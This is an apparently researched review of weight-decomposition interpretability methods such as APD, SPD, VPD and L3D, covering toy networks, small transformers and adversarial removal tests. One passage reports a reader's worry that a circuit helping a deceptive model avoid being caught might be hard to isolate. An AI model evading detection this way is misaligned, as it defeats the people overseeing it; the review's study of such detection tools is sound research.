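The task was meant to show a network computing 100 functions with 50 neurons, but the network probably doesn't do this in the way its designers thought. Bhagat and colleagues, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the network's fixed embedding slightly mixes the inputs, which adds an unintended mixing task to the intended one. The network's apparent advantage came from this mixing, since it grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

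The 100 components may still be right. Each input enters the network along its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, so it is natural to divide the first matrix by input, whatever the neurons do afterwards. But the same division would probably have appeared under either account of the computation, so finding the expected components was weak evidence that anyone had understood the mechanism.

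One way to be certain of the mechanism is to write the weights by hand. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* includes such a network, in which four switches turn four curves on and off, and each curve has ten neurons of its own. APD was especially hard to train on this network, even though the lack of shared neurons should have made the task easy, and the published result is the best-looking of many runs. Each component mostly captured one curve, but some contained weights that the network doesn't have, and parts of two curves' circuits ended up in the wrong components.

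The components APD selected nevertheless reproduced all four curves almost perfectly. In the one network where every weight had a known purpose, APD matched the outputs better than it recovered the mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise say of their later method that good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient. The researchers suspect that hand-written weights are harder for APD than trained ones. They may be right, but then the network whose mechanisms are best known is an unusual kind of network.

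Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network to reproduce the redundancy problem they had warned about. Suppose a network chooses between two options, and two mechanisms each add 10 to the correct option's score. The probability of the correct option is 0.999999998 with both mechanisms working and still 0.99995 with one removed, so a decomposition can leave one out with almost no effect on the output.

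In their network, the decomposition missed many of the components in the attention layers. These components were in the leftover part of the weights, which the method treats as removable. Random or adversarial ablation can't fix this, because the leftover holds one of two copies, and removing it is harmless as long as the other stays. Anyone using such a decomposition to erase the behaviour would remove the copy they could see and leave the other one working.

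### Which pieces belong together

VPD's clustering algorithm groups rank-one components that co-activate, meaning they are needed on the same inputs. An alternative is to group components whose changes push the output in similar directions. This approach uses the Fisher information, as NPEFF does, and is closer to the idea that circuits are directions in parameter space with a shared effect.

Mayner compared the two approaches in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an unreviewed experiment report shared through Goodfire. Mayner's preregistered main prediction was that Fisher similarity would perform better.

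The comparison used 20 existing decompositions of the multi-input networks described above, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD. Mayner changed only the similarity measure used to group the components. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the groups match the correct ones perfectly and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

| Similarity measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Co-activation | 0.992 |
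| K-FAC, which combines output gradients with the activations a matrix receives | 0.248 |
| Shuffled control | −0.001 |
| Fisher similarity | −0.012 |

In all four families of networks, co-activation scored at least 0.97 and Fisher similarity scored slightly below zero. K-FAC did much better on the VPD decompositions, reaching 0.80, so gradients have some use for grouping. Mayner left out ten output matrices from the VPD networks because their components failed a quality check.

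The prediction clearly failed, but these networks are close to the best case for co-activation. The correct groups consist of components that serve the same input. Inputs appear rarely and independently, so the components for one input are needed together and almost never alongside those for another. It is less obvious why Fisher similarity did no better than chance, since one would expect components that serve the same input to change the same output.

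The ranking reversed on 27 artificial decompositions with planted groups, where Fisher similarity scored 0.36 and co-activation scored about zero. Mayner doesn't count this as evidence that Fisher similarity is better, because co-activation carried no usable signal in that benchmark. The reversal does show that the better measure depends on how the test is built.

Mayner therefore tried the four-layer language model, which has 67 million parameters including embeddings. The original plan required training and test texts from different documents, but the dataset had no document labels, so Mayner wrote a new protocol before looking at any test results. The new protocol mainly compared co-activation with K-FAC and another gradient-based measure. Each method sorted the components into 1,024 groups and was scored by how much the model's predictions changed when only some of the groups were present.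 Co-activation did best, and Fisher similarity, included as a control, again did worse.

The co-activation groups also mattered more for particular behaviours than the gradient-based groups did. Given the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the model predicts "her". Removing the relevant co-activation groups lowered the log-probability of that word by 14.2, compared with less than 2 for the gradient-based groups. Restoring only the co-activation groups recovered almost all of the prediction, while restoring only the gradient-based groups recovered almost none. This is one of only 16 test prompts for pronouns, but the results for 60 prompts about closing brackets and similar marks also favoured the co-activation groups.

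However, removing the co-activation groups also did more damage to unrelated text. For the bracket prompts, the off-target KL divergence was about 6.2 higher than for one of the gradient-based measures, a very large difference. A group that disrupts everything will also disrupt the behaviour under study, so it may seem important partly because it is too broad. Mayner judged that co-activation's advantages outweighed this drawback. That is reasonable for someone who wants a compact description of the model, but less so for someone who wants to remove one behaviour and keep the rest.

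## What the components respond to in trained models

The correct decomposition of a trained language model is unknown, so researchers begin by collecting the inputs on which the model uses a component and checking whether they share a recognisable feature. If they do, this gives some support for recurrence but little evidence of isolation.

### Directions in a story model and an image classifier

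Chrisman and colleagues applied L3D to a middle attention block of TinyStories-8M, a small language model that writes simple children's stories. They chose attention because activation-based methods work poorly on it, and a middle block because they expected early blocks to track single words and late ones to track the next word. They learned 100 directions from 10,000 passages of 16 tokens each.

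To interpret a direction, they ranked another 10,000 passages by impact score, averaged over ten reference outputs. For the top passages they then listed the next words whose scores would change fastest along the direction. Here are four of the results:

| Direction | Share of inputs that use it | How the top passages end | Next words most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2.3% | "Thank" | you |
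| 71 | 8.0% | "Lily and", "Anna and" | Ben, Tom |
| 21 | 9.4% | "They went to the", "hide the letter under the" | hospital, couch |
| 76 | 41.1% | "play with his friends in the park" | with, and, a comma |

These four are among ten that Chrisman and colleagues say they cherry-picked. Their appendix lists the others too, and they consider most of them interpretable. But the part of the gradient that the directions failed to reconstruct was 40% as long as the full gradient (16% of its squared length), perhaps because 100 directions were too few.

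The usage figures are weaker evidence of sparsity than they appear. L3D kept 10% of the entries, so the average direction is used on 10% of inputs in any model. The only finding is how much usage varies between directions.

The full list also shows how closely the directions follow the wording of the stories. A typical story opens "Once upon a time, there was a little girl named Lily." Different directions have top passages that stop after "Once upon", "a time,", "there", "there was", "little", "girl", "named" and "Lily." It seems unlikely that the model needs a separate circuit for each step of one stock sentence, but it is possible because the sentence is so common in the training data.

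Directions 8, 19, 63 and 65 all have top passages that end in "did" or "does", with "not" as the most affected next word. They may be four circuits that handle negation in different contexts, or one circuit that L3D has divided. L3D could also split a single square across several directions in the toy network that computed squares. Direction 65 is used on 24% of inputs, and five passages are too few to show what it does on the rest.

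Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed a middle block of MobileNetV3-small, an image classifier, using 10,000 small photographs. The reconstruction error was lower, at 23%, but 40% of the directions went unused, and many of the others were harder to interpret. Some responded to animal faces, colours, backgrounds or particular objects. The researchers suspect that others respond to shapes that aren't obvious from whole images.

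They describe these results as mainly qualitative and obtained with little computing power or tuning. They had moved the toy networks' weights a finite distance, but did not do this with either of these models. The directions in the table therefore describe how the outputs respond to very small weight changes, and nobody has shown that a larger step along direction 59 would change "Thank you" and leave the rest of the story unchanged.

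### An induction head and two sports facts

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025) extended SPD from toy networks to transformers, which required changing the causal importance scores. SPD's original scoring networks processed each position separately, so they could give both uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" the same score, even though the second probably matters more for what follows. The paper added a small attention network that lets a word's score depend on the words around it.

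The first model tested was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLP layers. Each training sequence contained a special marker twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and the model had to output the token that followed the first marker. Only one two-step solution works for this task. The first layer has to add information to the token after the first marker showing that it follows the marker. The second layer then has to use that information to find the token from the final marker's position and copy it.

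SPD recovered both steps, using one component in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices and one in each of the second layer's query and key matrices. These components were active almost only at the expected positions, although the first layer's key component was also active at about 18% of the other positions. When the researchers withheld position information from the first layer's query, attention from the copied token to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09. This fits their account that the first layer finds the previous position.

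The second layer's value matrix needed 11 components, with about five active at a time. The researchers think it needed several because it must carry the identity of one token out of 128, which takes more than one dimension. Choosing five components out of 11 gives 462 combinations, enough for each token to have its own. If the model identifies tokens by these combinations, no single component stands for a particular token. This part of the circuit may therefore not be readable one component at a time, even though the circuit as a whole is readable.

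The second test ran GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD found 96 active components. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions for one athlete sharply lowered the probability of that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other's. For Bryant, the effect was largest when the researchers suppressed directions for both his first and last names. For Woods, the edit seemed to weaken only the link from Woods to golf, because the edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

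These are interpretable effects in a real model, but two sentences are too few to show that the components play the same role on other inputs. A component that is active on "Woods" and not on "Bryant" might be used for golfers, people called Tiger, surnames that are also common nouns, or only this sentence. The researchers checked the suppression on a further 100 synthetic facts, which could detect some of the damage an edit might do but doesn't show what else would activate the component.

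A decomposition based on so little text can also go wrong because most of the model is idle on two sentences, and training can use the idle parts to build a new, smaller circuit that produces the right answers. The paper replaces only a random selection of the layers at a time to try to prevent this, so that no component can rely on the others being present. It also cites earlier research in which people successfully edited a fact in a part of the network that did not store it. The successful suppression therefore does not prove that the first MLP layer stores the fact.

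### Ten thousand components in a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their four-layer model using far more text, drawn from The Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. VPD could use up to 38,912 components, divided equally among the layers, and used about a quarter of them.

| Layer | Components used at all | Average needed per position | Share of those used |
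|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Whole model | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

A component counts as used if its average causal importance is above one in a million. Layer 1 has fewer than a quarter as many used components as layer 0 or layer 3, even though every layer has the same number of weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to measure how readable the components are. A language model judge receives several passages on which one component is needed and one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The task gets easier the more the other passages have in common.

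They ran the same test on transcoders for the same model. VPD's components scored about as well as transcoders trained to imitate one layer at a time, and better than transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output. This held only after they discarded all cases where a component's importance was below 0.1. Without that cut-off, VPD's scores were drastically lower.

They defend the cut-off by saying that the weak cases contribute almost nothing to the model's performance. That is reasonable, but it means that two of the main results cover different sets. The average of 205 includes every component with a score above zero, all of which VPD marks as needed, while the good interpretability scores apply only to the stronger uses.

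The scores also measure only whether the examples are alike, not whether a description of them is correct. Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model to label each component, and some labels failed to identify what the component responds to. For example, two query components respond mainly to tokens just after the start of a text because of their position rather than their meaning, but the labels don't mention position.

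### Does a larger budget produce more components?

Transcoders and other activation-based methods tend to split their features when the researcher allows more of them. If VPD did the same with its components, it would be hard to claim that they existed in the model before the decomposition.

To test whether VPD uses more components when more are available, Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times their usual number, or from about 19,000 to 156,000. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, and sparsity and reconstruction quality stayed roughly the same. With transcoders, the number of features in use rose almost in proportion to the number available. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same stability for VPD or SPD on every other model they have decomposed, including toy networks and a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

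This is some of the best evidence for recurrence in a trained model. The result is also expected, because the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination discourages needless splitting. NPEFF failed a similar test, because its components split when Matena and Raffel allowed more of them.

The count of 6,500 to 7,000 is lower than the 9,972 in the table, though by definition it should be at least as high. It includes components that are active at least once in a million tokens, while the table includes those whose average importance is above one in a million. Importance never exceeds 1, so any component that meets the table's criterion must also meet the other. The comparison runs must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps in the cut-off for "active" or in which matrices they include. The difference doesn't affect the flat trend, but it is a reason not to quote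 either figure as the number of mechanisms in the model.

A stable count also doesn't show that the runs found the same components, since two runs could each use 7,000 components but divide the weights differently. All four runs presumably share the same penalties, which determine how small an effect VPD ignores. The flat count means that the budget doesn't determine how many components VPD uses, but the penalties still might.

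### Attention jobs that span several heads

Most research on attention treats the head as the unit of analysis, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD's components usually span several heads. In layer 1, every query and key component has weight in more than one head, and most have some in every head. The researchers call this weak evidence that computation is shared across heads, because a component could have weights in a head without doing anything useful there.

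To find out what the components do, they split up the attention score, the number that determines how much one position attends to another. In each head it is a sum over pairs of a query component i and a key component j:

score = Σ (rᵢ · hₜ) (uᵢᵀ R uⱼ) (rⱼ · hₛ).

Here hₜ is the activation vector at the current position, and hₛ is the one at an earlier position. The components read along the r vectors and write the u vectors in that head. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. A pair of query and key components contributes only if all three factors are large, meaning that the current activations contain what the query component reads, the earlier activations contain what the key component reads, and the vectors the two components write match at that distance.

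Query component 308 responds strongly to nearly all linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains". But its causal importance is usually high only if "it", "there" or "here" came before the verb, as in "there is a problem". After "she" or "they" it is mostly unneeded. This is because the two key components that best match component 308 respond to "it" and "there". If neither word occurred earlier, the product in the formula is close to zero however strongly the query component responds.

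"What the component responds to" can therefore mean the direction it reads or the cases in which the model depends on it, and these can differ. The direction corresponds to linking verbs, but the cases correspond to a grammatical construction that the component doesn't detect by itself. Even the pair detects the construction imperfectly, sometimes linking a verb to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

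### Circuits that are always on

Like many language models, this one has a head in layer 1 that mostly attends to the previous token. Other heads in the layer do the same to a lesser extent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to one query component and one key component, which the model needs at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions respectively. The pair matches best at short distances in several heads. When they removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query component in the layer made no visible difference to average attention.

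This mechanism clearly has an identifiable function and is almost always active. Chrisman and colleagues were unsure whether to include this kind of "scaffolding" in a decomposition.

The same query component also works with a key component that responds to punctuation, line breaks and common words such as "and". Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text. The key component is necessary at only 16% of positions, so this behaviour is intermittent even though the query component is always active. One can still interpret the components by describing them in pairs, but controlling them is harder because removing the query component to stop one behaviour would also stop the other.

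Sparsity helps less as circuits become more frequent. Suppose two circuits in one matrix are each needed at a fraction p of positions, independently of each other. A decomposition that separates them correctly needs an average of 2p components per position. A decomposition into two components that each mix the circuits needs both components whenever either circuit is in use, for an average of 2(2p − p²).

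| Each circuit needed at | Components per position, separated | Components per position, mixed | Saving from separating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of positions | 0.02 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | None |

At 100%, a penalty on the number of needed components can't favour the right split over a wrong one, just as it couldn't pick out two directions within the identity matrix. The penalty on frequent components doesn't help either, because both splits use two components all the time.

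After the method's release, a reader raised this problem in an online discussion with its developers. The reader suspected that the circuits most worth interpreting are useful on many tokens, such as a circuit that helps a deceptive model avoid being caught. That circuit might be rare in the original text predictor but active much of the time after later training. One of the developers answered that VPD can find components that are needed almost everywhere, citing the previous-token pair. He conceded that it would have trouble telling many circuits apart if they shared a layer and the model used all of them at every position of every prompt. He expects the problem to be much more manageable if the model doesn't use all of them practically all the time. In theory, separating two very frequent circuits still lowers the training loss unless they always occur together, though he did not know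 whether this would happen in practice.

The table supports both sides of this exchange. A saving remains at every frequency below 100%, but it is small at 90%, and training has to find it among thousands of other trade-offs. The previous-token pair was probably an easy case because it had one component in each matrix and a distinctive dependence on distance, so the researchers could recognise it once they looked. It doesn't test whether VPD could separate two constant mechanisms within the same matrix.

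### Why coherent examples are not enough

A component's examples can be coherent because of the data, so coherence alone doesn't show that the component performs a computation of its own.

In the identity matrix example, suppose legal text and baseball text produce activations at right angles to each other. The matrix can then be split so that each subject has its own component. Both components have coherent examples, and removing one does no harm on the other's text, yet the matrix still performs only one operation. Showing that the components are separate computations would also require evidence that the network treats legal text differently from baseball text at this point.

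L3D has a similar problem. Two passages that end in "Thank" have similar activations and the same likely next word, so whether or not the model has a separate circuit for "Thank you", their gradients will be similar and L3D would probably group the passages together.

Other components look coherent only if one reads just some of their examples. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how their model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". One of the components involved is active on women's names and on sentences about women, but also in unrelated contexts, many of them apparently scientific. Someone who saw only the examples about women would call it a component for femaleness.

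The same prompt shows how a readable explanation can leave out most of the mechanism. When the researchers searched for the fewest components that still predict "her", they found six. Two respond to the word "princess", two carry the information forward through attention, and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. The six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But when an adversarial search chose which of the other components to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that accounted for such adversarial choices kept 150 components, including a key component in layer 3 that the model needs at almost every token. Both sets contain the same two main paths, but the smaller one is much easier to read.

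### Decompositions of larger models

The four-layer model is tiny by current standards, and VPD's developers evaluated the method themselves. Two outside groups have since run VPD on larger models, but each was comparing it with its own method and decomposed single matrices instead of a whole network.

Cao and colleagues trained every method on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, using 2 billion tokens and an average of 32 active components per token. On Gemma-2-2B, VPD's intruder score was 0.20, the same as guessing, while their own method, ASPD, scored 0.62. They also measured how often two components are active together, as a share of the tokens on which at least one is active. This overlap averaged 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for ASPD. With only 32 of 36,864 components active on an average token, components that responded to unrelated things would almost never be active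 together, so VPD had largely failed to make its components respond to different things.

ASPD's good intruder score also needs careful interpretation. ASPD learns a set of activation features alongside the weight components, and each component is active exactly when its feature is. Researchers have found features of this kind readable for years, so the examples that activate the components are readable too. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects. An intruder score therefore can't establish that the network itself is divided where ASPD divides it, though ASPD may well be the better tool for labelling weights.

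In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested single matrices from GPT-2 small and from Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. They compared circuits only between methods that preserved the model's performance almost equally well. VPD preserved it well enough to be included only after they modified the method, training it to reproduce the output of the matrix instead of the output of the whole model. Cao and colleagues made a similar change, which improved VPD's interpretability, though not to the level of ASPD.

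Two groups arrived at the same repair, probably because the final output of a deep model carries only a faint signal about any one matrix in the middle. If so, the poor results may show that VPD is hard to train in this setting, not that larger models lack separable parts. Neither experiment repeats the original one, in which VPD decomposed all 24 matrices together. Competitors also have less reason than VPD's developers to tune it carefully.

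Yan and colleagues write a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each resulting unit reads from a few activations and writes to a few others, but nothing requires a unit to be inactive on most inputs. Yan and colleagues still found small sets of units that were enough for particular tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, when they fixed all other units at their average values. A small circuit for one task can therefore exist without the sparse use that L3D and VPD are designed to find, and finding one does not by itself show that the rest of the network was inactive.

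## Removal experiments: whether inactive components can be left out

A small set of components can be enough for a task even when the rest of the network is also active. Testing whether the rest is inactive requires removing it and measuring how much worse the model performs. Bushnaq and colleagues did this in several ways with their four-layer model.

### Running on the needed components alone

The researchers mainly measure cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The original model's cross-entropy is 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7% (e^−2.71). In every other row below, the researchers also removed the part of the weights that no component covers.

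| What remains | Cross-entropy | Typical probability of the right token | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Needed components, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 5.8% | 26.9% |
| Components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| Components with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 5.2% | 11.3% |
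| Every component, scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8.0% |

The most literal test keeps the components whose importance is above zero and deletes all the others. That leaves an average of 205 of the 9,972 components at each position, and the typical probability of the correct token falls by about a fifth. Random removal does less harm because it leaves an unneeded component at half strength on average. Scaling every component by its importance does more harm because it also weakens components that are partly needed.

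The last column gives each loss as a share of the original training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues find the point in the training run at which the original model had the same cross-entropy, and report the share of the run's total compute used by then. The run had 100,000 steps and covered about 52 billion tokens, so a value of 9.4% means that the reduced model predicts text about as well as the original did after 9,400 steps.

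The compute figure looks much worse than the 0.28 rise in cross-entropy, though both describe the same result, because training lowers the loss quickly at first and slowly later, so the last few hundredths take most of the compute. Dropping only the leftover part raises the loss by about 0.01, which is equivalent to losing 17.6% of the training compute. Cross-entropy is a fair guide to how the reduced model handles ordinary text, but the compute figure is a better warning for anyone studying what the model learned late in training.

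If anything, the compute figure is too high. The learning rate fell gradually over the whole run, so updates to the model were still large after 9,400 steps. A run planned to end at that step would probably have reached a lower loss.

Few researchers report this measure, and Bushnaq and colleagues found one result to compare with their own. In that experiment, a sparse autoencoder (the usual tool for sparse dictionary learning) with 16 million features replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10%. Bushnaq and colleagues' method recovers 8% to 27% while replacing every layer. But the two models differ greatly, and the comparison assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well.

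Another experiment compared VPD with transcoders on the same four-layer model, replacing all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active parts, VPD damaged the predictions less than the transcoders did, however the parts were counted. Part of this advantage came from the training objective, since VPD learns to preserve the final output while transcoders usually learn to imitate each layer. When both methods were trained on the same objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, but it held up better than the transcoders on objectives it had not been trained for.

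### Choosing the removals that do most harm

The next test applies VPD's search for harmful removals to 128 passages of 512 tokens. The search picks one strength for each component and uses it wherever the model supposedly doesn't need that component. The table shows how far the output then diverges from the original model's.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
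| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |
| All weight matrices set to zero, for comparison | 67.2 |

After 20 steps, the altered model gives the tokens that the original expected about 2.3 times less probability on average (e^0.83), and its text still makes some sense. After 160 steps, the model is useless. Its divergence is 25.3, while spreading the probability evenly over all 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8 (ln 50,277), so the model concentrates its probability on the wrong tokens.

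Longer searches probably don't move the strengths further, since every strength must stay between zero and one. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend taking smaller steps in longer searches, so that a long search tunes the combination more finely. If they followed that rule here, the table shows how the damage grows as the choice of what to remove becomes more precise.

At a typical position, VPD marks about 9,770 of the components in use as inactive. The model still works when all of them are removed together or when a random selection is removed, but removing certain selections breaks it. Many of these components must therefore have effects that are small or offset by the effects of others. The results support sparsity in the sense that a few components can produce most of the prediction, but not in the stronger sense that the rest do nothing.

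Someone who wants to control a model by erasing its knowledge of chemistry would choose components by subject, and these may well push the output in related directions. Random tests could miss the resulting damage, while a long search for the worst selection could greatly exaggerate it. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest improving the search by concentrating on groups of components that other passages in the same batch need, which would bring it closer to this case.

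### Six components or 150

The averages don't show what happens to a single prediction, such as "her" after "The princess lost". To get the sets of six and 150 components described earlier, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the decomposition and learned new importance scores that only had to keep "her" likely at that position. For the larger set, they also trained the scores to keep "her" likely when the other components were removed randomly or adversarially. The table gives the probability of "her", which is 0.586 in the full model.

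| Components kept | Others deleted | Others at random strengths | Others at strengths chosen by a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The search in the last column had only four steps, but that was enough to refute the six-component account, because the six components make "her" likely without suppressing the parts of the network that favour other words. When the search keeps those parts and removes whatever balances them, the network predicts another word. Random removal rarely finds such a combination. Training on random removal produced a set of 14 components, but the search again pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

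Even the set of 150 components is incomplete, since the search lowered the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. A similar analysis of "The prince lost his crown" kept 160 components, and the search lowered the probability of "his" from 0.512 to 0.383. The two large sets share 95 components at the same positions, including the ones that detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. This overlap is modest evidence that the same components recur across sentences, although these two sentences are nearly identical.

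The small sets often predict the answer better than the model itself, which Bushnaq and colleagues treat as a further sign of unfaithfulness. That argument is weak, because the set of 150 also does so, with a probability of 1.000. All these sets come from training that rewards a high probability for the right word, so they can all give it a higher probability than the model does. The collapse under the search is much better evidence of unfaithfulness.

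Bracket closing gives a similar result. After "<u, v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Removing one MLP component from the full model lowers this to 0.158, removing a different one instead lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model's predictions then shift towards other closing marks, so it still seems to represent that something is open, but no longer which kind of bracket.

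To check whether these two components back each other up, we can convert the probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Removing one component lowers the log-odds by 1.86, and removing the other lowers them by 1.32. If these effects added up, removing both would leave a probability of 0.048, which is almost exactly what happened. If the components backed each other up, removing both would have lowered the log-odds by more than the sum of the separate effects.

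Removal tests can mislead, as attention in layer 1 shows. Deleting the relevant attention outputs from the full model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model relies on them. But if everything outside this prompt's robust set of 158 components is deleted first, deleting the same outputs leaves the probability at about 1.000, and they look irrelevant. When the search controls the other components, the probability falls to 0.021, which agrees with the full-model result.

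A large effect from removing a component doesn't always show that the component has a specific role. One attention output component in layer 3 is essential for predicting the bracket, but Bushnaq and colleagues think this is because it sets the typical size of the activations. Deleting the other layer 3 attention output components in the set lowers the bracket's probability only to 0.498.

### The charge against other circuit-finding methods

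Researchers have often looked for circuits by learning a mask over neurons, weights or attention heads and keeping the smallest set that still performs the task. Based on the cases above, Bushnaq and colleagues think that circuits found this way are likely to be unfaithful if nobody has tested them against adversarial removal, and they believe this applies to a large fraction of the literature.

The earlier methods differ from VPD in ways that make the worry plausible. They remove only what the learned mask specifies, so they test one combination of removals instead of a range. They usually learn one mask for a set of inputs, and the units they mask are built into the architecture, so each may do several jobs. Methods that replace activations instead of masking weights must also choose a replacement, such as zero or an average, and the choice can affect the result.

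But the evidence for this criticism comes from circuits in one small model that VPD had already decomposed. It is a good reason to test published circuits the same way, but it doesn't show how many would fail.

Researchers who use those methods do not seem to have replied directly as of October 2026. They could answer that they often ask a narrower question. Someone who wants to know how the model gets from "princess" to "her" rather than "his" may not care about every component that suppresses unrelated words. The six components do well on this question. Deleting one of them, an attention component in layer 3, from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". Running the princess sentence on the six components found for "prince" also gives "his".

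They could also object that the search puts the network into a state no text would produce, so a failure there is weak evidence about normal operation. But a network with only six components left is not in a normal state either. Anyone who accepts its success as evidence needs a reason to dismiss its failure when a few other components are added back.

A small circuit can identify components that make the difference between two answers, but it can't show that the rest of the network plays no part. A researcher who plans to edit the rest needs separate evidence for that.

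### How much robustness to demand

VPD's own decomposition fails the long searches, so the same criticism could apply to it. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that it is less robust than they would like, but they consider complete robustness the wrong goal, because a search could also add up the harmless interference between circuits that share weights.

Using the same strengths for all 128 passages limits how closely they can match the noise, because the noise differs between passages. Bushnaq and colleagues add that even if a practical edit happened to match the noise on some input, the model would misbehave there but mostly work as expected on other inputs.

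A rough calculation gives some idea of how much damage interference could explain. Suppose that every unneeded component disturbs every prediction by a small, independent, random amount. The search sets n ≈ 39,000 strengths and tries to spoil P = 65,536 predictions, so it can't suit them all. A standard result about random matrices limits the average squared disturbance to about

3(1 + √(n/P))² ≈ 9.4

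times the disturbance from random removal. Random removal raised the cross-entropy by 0.13, and for small disturbances the KL divergence grows with their square. Interference alone could therefore produce a divergence of about 1.2.

The results for 20 and 40 steps (0.83 and 1.35) are close to this limit, while those for 160 and 320 steps are more than 20 and 30 times the limit, respectively. By this estimate, the short searches may be finding little more than harmless interference, but the long ones are finding real faults in the decomposition.

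The estimate assumes that disturbances only add up. In a deep network they can also grow from layer to layer, as in the "seizures" of the hand-built rotation network. Such growth could produce a large divergence even if the decomposition were correct. To distinguish this from a faulty decomposition, one could find the most harmful strengths on one batch of text and apply them to a fresh batch. If the damage carried over, that would suggest a systematic fault.

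Bushnaq and colleagues propose judging robustness by the removals people would actually perform. This is sensible for someone with a specific edit in mind. It is less satisfying for the larger aim of combining explanations of single outputs into an account of the whole network, because nobody can list in advance all the combinations that would involve. The team suspects that much higher robustness is still achievable, partly because their current search method is fairly primitive.

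### Decomposing only what one kind of text needs

Someone who wants to remove one ability doesn't need every part of the network. In a paper accepted at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the parts that a chosen kind of text uses. They call the method targeted parameter decomposition, and write each weight matrix as

W′ = Σ mᵢ uᵢrᵢᵀ + m_Δ (W − Σ uᵢrᵢᵀ).

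The first sum contains the rank-one components, each with its own strength mᵢ. The second term is a single component that contains everything else in the matrix. VPD has a similar leftover component but is designed to keep it small and useless, whereas the one here may hold most of the network.

Training alternates between the chosen text and ordinary text:

1. On the chosen text, a search may remove the catch-all and the unneeded components in whatever combination does most harm. The output therefore has to come from the needed components.
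2. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays at full strength, while the unneeded components take random strengths.
3. A penalty discourages the use of components on both kinds of text, but using the catch-all is free.

As a result, a mechanism that the model uses only on ordinary text ends up in the catch-all, where it incurs no penalty. The ordinary text also constrains the components. Without it, a component only has to behave correctly on the narrow range of activations that the chosen text produces, and can do anything on others.

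Vigouroux and Sharkey first tried this on the toy network with 100 input functions. With three inputs as the target, the method found exactly three components in the input matrix and converged in about 500 steps, compared with about 2,500 for a full decomposition.

They then decomposed the four-layer language model on CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computing used for the full decomposition and returned 1,638 components, with an average of 89.6 needed at a time. The divergence under adversarial removal was 0.45. They say this matches or exceeds the accuracy of the full decomposition, but CSS is a much narrower kind of text, so the two figures come from tasks that aren't equally hard.

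Next, they deleted the catch-all and ran the model on the 1,638 components alone. The divergence from the original model was about 0.6 on CSS files and at least 2 on every other language they tried. On those other languages, the model tended to repeat one token, such as "the" for English and "count" for Python.

The submodel fails on other languages, which shows that its components are specialised. But a separate model trained only on CSS would fail there too, so this is not evidence that the submodel computes CSS in the same way as the original. Better evidence is that the CSS predictions survive when a search mixes parts of the original weights back in.

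The reverse, removing CSS and keeping the rest, is harder because other text uses many of the same components. Vigouroux and Sharkey shortlisted components that are often active on CSS and rarely on general text. One of these responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. In the examples they show, removing a shortlisted component worsened predictions on CSS and left those on other languages unchanged. This is evidence that some of the components can be isolated, but the whole "CSS circuit" can't be removed separately because other text also uses the other components.

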